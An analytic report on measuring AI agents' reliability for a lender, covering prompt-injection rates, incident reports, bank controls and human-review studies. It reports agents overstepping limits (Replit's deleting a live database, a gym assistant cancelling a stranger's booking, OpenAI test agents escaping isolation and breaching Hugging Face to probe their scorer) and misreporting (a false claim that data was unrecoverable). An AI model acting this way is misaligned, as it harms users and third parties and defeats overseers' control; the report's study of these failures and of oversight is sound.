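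The best-measured attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an uploaded document. The language model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's documents as text in the same prompt, and it may follow instructions hidden in the documents instead of the lender's.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100.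 The difference is probably because nearly every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts. A lender would overstate the danger of repeated attacks if it extrapolated from the single-attempt rate by assuming independence, but would understate it badly if it looked only at the 4.7%.

Recent models do much better. Developers publish many of the figures in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the card's main results. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that compares models from several developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models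 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its first results.

| Model | Source of the figure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | System card, browser test with 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | System card, general Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, up to 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker, up to 15 attacks | 2.5% |
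| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 94.3% |

Even if the 129 scenarios in the first row were a random sample, zero successes would only put the success rate below about 2.3%. The scenarios also cover only attacks that the testers knew about. *GPT-Red* (2026) states that OpenAI's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score may reflect an easy test. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that attackers are becoming more sophisticated.

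The figures also depend heavily on how testers count. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser with improved safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The 63% figure for the same model is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The tests and safeguards also differed.

An agent's environment can matter as much as its model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

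A buyer may not find comparable numbers for every model. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published attack success rates for four kinds of use and showed how some of them rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published one score for known attacks on connected services, and Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3. The lender should ask for the success rate over many attempts, in a set-up like its own, against attackers who adapt. Even then, it would be safer to assume that some attack will succeed and to withhold any permission that would let it do serious harm.

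### What voids the calculation

Clean trials are evidence only about the agent that completed them, so any change to the agent calls for requalification. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same rule to repairs, since a bad fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. If the lender's agent fails once in 2,995 trials and the supplier corrects the fault, the lender can't discard the failure and keep the other 2,994 results unless it can show that the fix affected nothing else. Otherwise, it has to start counting again.

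Frequent updates therefore limit what a lender can show from live cases. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version handles about 10,000 applications. Even with no serious failures, that many cases would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. The lender could not support a claim of 1 in 10,000 before the next version arrived.

An agent's overall failure rate can rise when the mix of cases changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose it fails on 1 in 2,000 salaried applicants and 1 in 50 self-employed ones. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, it will have about 28 serious failures a year. If the lender advertises to small businesses and that share rises to 10%, it will have 98. The lender can limit this problem by calculating a separate rate for each important group, but each group then needs its own 3/p clean trials.

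The formula counts a trial as clean if nobody detects a failure in it. If reviewers notice only half of the serious failures, 2,995 apparently clean trials support a failure rate of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. If they notice none, every trial will look clean, however many are run. An underwriter who misunderstands an income rule will approve the agent's work when it makes the same mistake. Some errors also leave no evidence in the lender's own records. The lender finds out when a borrower defaults, but it usually never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. The lender can estimate how many failures its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the files they check.

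## Deployed agents: incident reports, surveys and usage records

The lender can plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch known mistakes. Deployed agents also fail in ways that nobody thought to test for, and evidence of those failures comes from incident reports, surveys of organisations that run agents, and logs.

### An instruction that the agent ignored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 company executives, and then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway and recovered everything.

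The backup limited the harm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan. Until then, a written instruction had been the only barrier between the agent and the live data. The agent might have scored well on a test of how often it followed instructions, and the test would still have missed this weakness, because a single lapse was enough to cause the damage. The agent's false message was a second failure, since an owner who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand.

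### A gym booking

An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book a popular morning class at his gym. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on Anthropic's Claude. It reserved places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew also asked whether he could move up from fourth in the queue for another class. The assistant cancelled the reservation of the person in first place and took that slot for him.

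The assistant then reported that the booking system did not check who was cancelling whose reservation. Andrew asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not, and the other member would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. He had the assistant write to the gym's software supplier about the flaw.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Andrew asked the assistant to move him up. That wording would make the agent's action closer to his request, although he did not tell it to remove anyone in either version. In a statement of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

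The harm was small because it involved only a place in a gym class. The underlying weakness was that the gym's software displayed limits to members on its website but did not enforce them. Nobody had tested this agent on this website, and the gym had never agreed to such a test. According to IBTimes UK, the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, but Andrew had only asked about a gym class.

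### Break-ins by agents under test

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. ČT24, a Czech public news channel, calls this the only known case comparable in seriousness to the break-in at Hugging Face a month later. Its one-sentence account gives no cause, so a lender could not tell from it which control to check.

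Much more is known about the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had been measuring the maximum cyber capability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its public products and relied on isolation from the internet to contain the test. The models got past that isolation, exploited software vulnerabilities and entered the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations.

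METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. ČT24 reports that the models were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scoring program worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers would not have removed the main motive.

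The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Earlier checks had missed the flaw in the isolation, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July, when it identified its agents as the likely attackers and moved to contain them. Other developers have had similar failures. ČT24 reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and that Google confirmed a test in May in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies.

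These accounts are useful mainly because they show what caused each failure. Replit's agent could reach a live database, the gym's server accepted cancellations from anyone, and OpenAI's test environment had a way out. In each case, a technical limit was missing or faulty, and the agent's instructions did not make up for it. The lender can look for the same weakness in its own systems without knowing how common it is elsewhere. It could log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a record, open another applicant's file or write to an address outside the approved list. If any attempt succeeded, the lender would have found a fault that might not show up in thousands of trials where nothing went wrong.

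### Why incident counts are not rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Incident reports record some of the failures but almost never the number of opportunities, which engineers call exposure. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want registries to publish how many agents are in use, how many hours the agents work or how many tool calls they make. California's reports on self-driving cars are more informative than lists of AI incidents because they include the miles driven.

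A trend in incident reports is hard to interpret without a record of how much the agents were used. If reported incidents double in a year while the number of runs quadruples, the reported rate has halved. The rate also depends on the unit. An agent that makes 20 tool calls per application and has one serious failure in 1,000 applications has one in 20,000 tool calls, and its supplier would prefer to quote the smaller rate.

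The count of incidents is also incomplete. The number that become public is

N × p × d × r

where N is the number of tasks, p is the failure rate, d is the share of failures that somebody detects, and r is the share of detected failures that somebody reports publicly. Suppose the lender's agent handles 40,000 applications and seriously fails on one in 1,000, which makes 40 failures. If the lender's staff notice half of them and the lender reports a fifth of those, the public learns of four. Anyone who divided four by 40,000 would conclude that the agent fails once in 10,000 applications, which is a tenth of the true rate.

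Publicity distorts the count in the other direction, because unusual cases attract many reports. ABC News published the gym story on 10 August, and other outlets and a government agency soon took it up. *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) is the case's entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI system generated the summary, and the OECD does not present the entry as its official view. Someone counting articles would count this incident several times and would probably miss a loan refused because of a misread payslip.

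### 122 runs with the safeguards off

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). The affected runs averaged almost two such actions each, so dividing 19 by 122 to report a rate of 16% would be misleading. If the 122 runs were a random, independent sample, the true share of runs with unsanctioned actions would probably lie between about 4% and 15%.

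That range covers only chance variation in the sample. The larger problem is that the institute ran these tests with internet access on and safeguards off. Pan and colleagues classify them as cyber evaluations, whose tasks are very different from assessing loans. The 8% is the share of runs with an unsanctioned action under those conditions. To estimate a rate for normal service, an institution would also need to know, at least, how often ordinary work gives the agent a comparable opportunity to exceed its authority and how often safeguards would stop the attempt.

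The institute's result is compatible with the lender having one unsanctioned action about every three years or about 164 a year. The first rate assumes that one application in 1,000 presents an opportunity for one and that safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. The second assumes that one application in ten presents an opportunity and that safeguards stop only half of the attempts.

The lender also cannot treat 8% as an upper limit, because its agent reads documents from strangers, some of whom may be fraudsters, and uses tools that the institute did not test. The result is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and for showing that an institution should not depend on a model's restraint when the model has open internet access.

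About 58% of the 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, but they were exchanging messages, and one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. Statistically, they are therefore much closer to one trial than to 1,200. Their behaviour does show how quickly a failure can spread among agents that can communicate, which the lender should consider before it runs many copies of its agent on a shared system.

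### Customers' agents in bank accounts

Banks encounter agents they neither built nor approved. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said large American banks were detecting such agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions.

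CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Mills told CBS News that the agents had not hacked or emptied accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, objected that most of the activity Axios described involved agents that customers had authorised. In his view, this might break a bank's terms but was in no way a cyberattack.

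Sacks's distinction is sound, but banks often cannot apply it. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access by itself. A count of "unauthorised agents" may therefore combine agents that banks have not approved with agents that disobeyed their users, and only the second group is evidence of unreliability.

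The reports also conflict on how widespread the problem is. Axios named Morgan Stanley among the banks trying to contain the risk, but a spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays a Reuters report in which a banking source said banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. Reuters found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

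National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes how four institutions responded in October 2026:

| Institution | Policy on customers' agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not act inside accounts | Read-only access to data through approved providers |
| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through certain providers |
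| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Is developing connections through which agents can read information |
| Wells Fargo | Customers use agents at their own risk, under terms effective from 24 November | Agent access, which the bank may limit or end at any time |

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gave the only count, saying that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks an agent trying to move a client's money. Such attempts are therefore routine at one large firm, but the count does not show what share of agents make them, how many get through or how many clients had asked for the transfer. A rise in the figure could reflect wider use of agents or better detection by Schwab.

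The new contract terms could also make failures harder to count. Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. From January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the agent also moves her savings to another bank, which she never wanted. Under either set of terms, the bank could treat the transfer as authorised, and a fraud team that counts only unauthorised transactions would then record no failure.

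Banks also have a commercial reason to block even perfectly reliable agents. The National Law Review cites a warning that agents could automatically move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%. This could cost banks $47 billion a year, by one estimate. The security concerns may still be justified, but a bank's decision to block agents is weak evidence of how often they misbehave.

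### Banks' own agents

All the major American banks also run their own agents, in areas such as wealth management and payments. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized banks had begun restricting these agents after the Hugging Face incident. Some set up internal teams to study how OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions and to look for similar weaknesses in the banks' own systems.

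The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources, and some of its claims have more sources than others. Four sources said banks were limiting what internal agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two described tighter limits on credentials and stricter isolation of test environments. Only one said banks were limiting how long agents could keep working.

A time limit can reduce harm, but it doesn't make an agent more accurate. If an agent has a constant chance of failure per minute, two half-hour runs are as likely to include a failure as one hour-long run. But a person or a program can check the work between the two runs, before the agent builds on a mistake. The limit also restricts how much damage one faulty run can do before somebody intervenes.

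Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* carries further details from the same Reuters report:

- **Records.** Banks are keeping activity logs and security controls out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of its actions. One source said institutions need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it.
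- **Borrowed identities.** Banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials.
- **Shutdown.** They are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started.
- **Backup.** Some are testing how to continue loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews if they have to shut an agent down.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If the imaginary lender disconnected its agent, its underwriters would have to prepare 160 applications a day themselves. If they couldn't, managers might hesitate to switch off an agent that was making mistakes.

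One source concluded from the OpenAI incident that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions. Lemkin's experience with Replit supports this. Naresh Raheja, an independent specialist and former OCC official, told Reuters that deployed agents can also behave in ways that testing and validation did not identify, and that banks were therefore putting more emphasis on monitoring.

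Reuters' sources said that no bank had so far been affected by an incident like the Hugging Face one. This is mildly reassuring, but it puts no upper limit on the failure rate, because the sources did not say how many runs the banks' agents had completed or how reliably the banks would notice a failure. The banks' new controls show what worries them, but Reuters does not compare failures before and after the controls were introduced, so a lender cannot tell which controls work.

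### What surveys add

A survey of a group of organisations or systems can show how common a practice is within that group. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined a survey of 306 people who build agents with 20 interview-based case studies. It found that 68% of agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. An off-the-shelf model, adapted only through instructions, was used by 70%, and 74% relied mainly on human judgement for evaluation. The builders named reliability as their greatest difficulty.

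Stopping an agent early and having a person review its work let builders use a model that would be unreliable if left alone. These choices fit the theory of accumulating errors, because a short run gives an agent fewer chances to go wrong. They also help explain how agents can be useful in business while scoring badly on long benchmark tasks.

The percentages describe practice, not how often agents fail. An organisation that reports using people to evaluate its agent may not know how many errors they miss. Builders who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and a company that abandoned its agent after a bad experience is less likely to appear in a study of agents in production. Interviews can explain why a team chose short runs or human checks, but 20 cases are too few to estimate how often such teams encounter serious failures. The study dates from 2025, and practice may have changed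 since as models became able to handle longer tasks.

Such a survey is most useful to the lender as a comparison with its own plans. The lender's agent takes about 20 steps before an underwriter reads the draft, more than most agents in the survey took unattended. The lender could add a check after the agent calculates the applicant's income, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

### What usage records add

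Developers' logs record what agents did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed how its coding agent, Claude Code, was used, and how its models were used through other companies' software. Half of Claude Code's turns (the stretches of work between user messages) lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

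These figures record the agent's own working time, unlike METR's time horizons, and a turn can be long because the agent is stuck. The rise shows that some users were letting Claude Code work alone for longer, but that does not prove the work was correct.

Anthropic also used Claude to classify the actions that agents took through other companies' software. About half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 20 tool calls per application, the lender's agent makes 800,000 calls a year, so the same rate would mean 6,400 irreversible actions. The lender's true number would probably be much higher, because its agent sends letters to many applicants and can't take them back. Counting irreversible actions also doesn't measure how many were mistakes.

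Usage records list every run or tool call, which gives the denominator for an error rate, but they are a weak source for the number of errors. If an agent misreads an applicant's fortnightly payslip as monthly, the log records a file opened, a number extracted and a draft saved, just as it would for a correct reading. Developers usually don't learn the outcome of the decision, and an absence of complaints may mean only that the affected applicants never discovered the error.

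The lender can fill this gap by checking some of the runs that look clean. Suppose its staff have noticed 20 serious failures among a year's 40,000 applications. Underwriters then recheck a random sample of 1,000 applications in which nobody had noticed a problem, and find two more. That rate suggests about 80 missed failures, for a total of about 100, or one in 400 applications. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 290, but the lender's log may contain only a fifth of the real total. The estimate also assumes that the underwriters catch every error in the files they recheck.

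## Experiments on human review: how many errors a reviewer catches

Underwriters also miss errors, so their signature on a draft does not prove that the draft is right. The protection they give depends on the share of errors they catch:

errors that get through = agent's error rate × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

If an agent is wrong once in 500 cases and its reviewer catches half of the errors, one case in 1,000 still goes wrong. The lender would receive 80 wrong drafts a year and make 40 wrong decisions. If it could tolerate only four a year, its underwriters would have to catch 95% of the errors.

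Reviewers may catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose 60 of the 80 wrong drafts contain a wrong figure, which underwriters catch 80% of the time. In the other 20, the model overlooked a document, which underwriters notice 10% of the time. Thirty errors get through. If a new model got half as many figures wrong, the number of wrong drafts would fall from 80 to 50, but the number of errors that get through would fall only from 30 to 24.

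The formula also leaves out correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change. If underwriters do this to one correct draft in 1,000, they add about 40 wrong decisions a year, as many as they let through in the first example. This can happen in practice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which more frequent exceptions by hiring managers were associated with worse hires on average.

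### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Most of the experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against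 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a much larger effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

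In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch. They had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them an AI agent's answers and sources and let them revise their own answers. In 48 cases the doctor had been right and the agent was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65%. That figure overstates how well reviewers catch errors, since it covers only cases in which they already knew the answer. When doctors judged that a source supported the agent's wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, a lender should not assume that links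 to the payslips will make its underwriters more sceptical.

Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the agent's help, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

Two other studies had very different results on how well doctors check AI-drafted text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in draft messages to patients. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, cites a study in which human checking cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. Reviewers have good reason to read closely when nearly two-thirds of the notes contain a serious error.

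Pathologists also did well in one trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help and were misled into adopting a wrong AI output in 12 of them, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so the pathologists were misled in 10% of the readings where they could have been. That is still far better than the radiologists' result. The pathologists faced the model's real errors, while the mammogram experiment used simulated ones, but the trials differ in too many other ways to say which difference mattered.

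### Recruiters and lenders

In the experiment closest to the lender's case, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so human oversight did not filter out the discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

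One likely reason is that discrimination rarely shows in a single file. An underwriter who reads one refusal at a time, however carefully, cannot see that the agent refuses women more often than men with the same income. To detect this, the lender would have to compare decisions across thousands of applicants.

A good agent may also make reviewers careless. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters that found evidence of "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones.

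### Missing what is rare

People who search for something rare often overlook it when it appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, a laboratory study motivated by airport screening and mammography. A later paper, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them.

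Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers under clinical conditions, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

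If four underwriters share the lender's drafts and one draft in 500 is wrong, each of them sees a wrong one about every 12 working days. Underwriters who see errors this rarely may catch a smaller share of them, which would offset some of the benefit of a more accurate agent. If an early agent is wrong in one case in 50 and the underwriters catch 90% of its errors, 80 wrong decisions a year get through. If its successor is wrong in one case in 500, but the underwriters have grown used to good drafts and catch only half of its errors, 40 a year get through. The number of wrong decisions falls by only half, even though the new agent makes a tenth as many errors.

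These studies used pictures, and reading a loan file is a different task. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, which could affect underwriters too.

Adding reviewers does not always catch more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined several people's judgements of each image. This usually reduced errors, but when targets appeared in only 10% of images, the group missed more of them than its average member did. If each of three independent reviewers misses an error 60% of the time, a majority vote misses it 65% of the time. If one objection were enough to stop the draft, the three would miss the error only 22% of the time, but they would raise more false alarms.

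### Why agents are harder to review

An underwriter who checks an agent's draft may have to check 20 steps as well as the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had been put in a shopping cart, although the cart held two.

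The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. All three studies were small, so they provide better evidence of how reviewers go wrong than of how often they do.

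An agent's explanation can make its errors harder to catch, because the text may not describe how the agent reached its result. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors of their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises wider research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task, and can increase it otherwise. For example, a reviewer can check a link to the payslip line showing the pay period more easily than a paragraph about the applicant's general creditworthiness.

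In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work. Participants readily identified faults that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. Many had tested the program in a general way that could not have exposed the fault. Similarly, an underwriter who checks only that every field in a draft has an entry would not find an incorrect one.

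### What approval rates show

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are safe, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If an agent were right 99.8% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of its work. Researchers have to plant bad requests to measure how many of them reviewers approve.

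Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result because it sells the filter as part of its product. Developers may also be more careful in real work than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own at stake. A filter that blocked every command would score 100%, so a buyer also needs to know how often this one blocks safe commands.

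In the same data, the testers would have added little to the filter. The filter missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, or 5%. A lender that puts an automated check before its underwriters should therefore measure how many of the errors that get past the check the underwriters catch, rather than assume they will catch their usual share.

### Approval and monitoring

In the usual terms, given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" monitors the agent and intervenes when something looks wrong. Someone "over the loop" only sets objectives and reviews overall results, so their review comes too late to help an individual applicant.

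| | Approval before an action | Monitoring with power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to check each case | Enough delay between an action and its lasting effect |
| Information | The source documents and the exact action that will follow | Useful alerts and a live record of what the agent has changed |
| Authority | Freedom to refuse, without a penalty for slowing the work | Power to stop the agent at once and reverse its actions |
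| Common failure | Approving out of habit | Noticing too late |

Reviewing the lender's 160 drafts at ten minutes each takes about 27 hours, a full day's work for four underwriters. If the agent instead asked permission for each of its 20 steps, the underwriters would receive 3,200 requests a day. Even at ten seconds each, which is too little time for a proper check, these would take nine hours.

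Monitoring scales better but depends on being able to undo the agent's actions. If the agent pays out a loan within seconds, an underwriter who reads the alert hours later is too late to reverse it. The lender could hold every payment for a day to give the underwriter time to stop it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the action. The user should see a plan before consequential work begins, confirm steps that are irreversible or unusual, and be able to pause the agent or take over at any time. Showing the plan first fits Anthropic's finding that people scrutinise plans more than commands. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers already set limits in advance and plan jointly with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. They also take shortcuts, such as treating passed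 tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

### Designs that catch more errors

**Planted errors.** Airport scanners in many countries project images of fictitious weapons into passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea on 102 students searching for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T, followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets the students found without increasing false alarms. Many other remedies had failed in earlier research, including forced delays and showing people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at.

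The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. If the lender plants only misread payslips, its underwriters may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing an unauthorised email. The lender therefore has to plant errors that cover every kind of serious failure it can think of.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. This does not fully prevent the problem, since the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had recorded their own answers first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones. The underwriter also spends time on work the agent was meant to save. The lender could reduce this work by asking for only one independent figure, such as annual income, before the draft appears.

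**Routing by confidence.** If an agent's confidence is lower for its wrong drafts than for its correct ones, reviewers can focus on the low-confidence drafts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. At the lender's volume, reviewers would check 63 drafts a day with the first system and 47 with the second.

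Confidence signals can also help a person who reads every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped, and a traffic light will stay green if the rating models all make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

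Cases that look safe still need some review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect of such review in the main American food-assistance programme. It assumed that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of those, which leaves 36% of detectable errors uncorrected. When the AI was assumed to flag only 60%, checking just the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to their error target, and adding ordinary review of the unflagged cases raised that number to 25. These rates are assumptions, but the same reasoning would apply to any agent that is sometimes confidently wrong.

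### How an institution can measure its own reviewers

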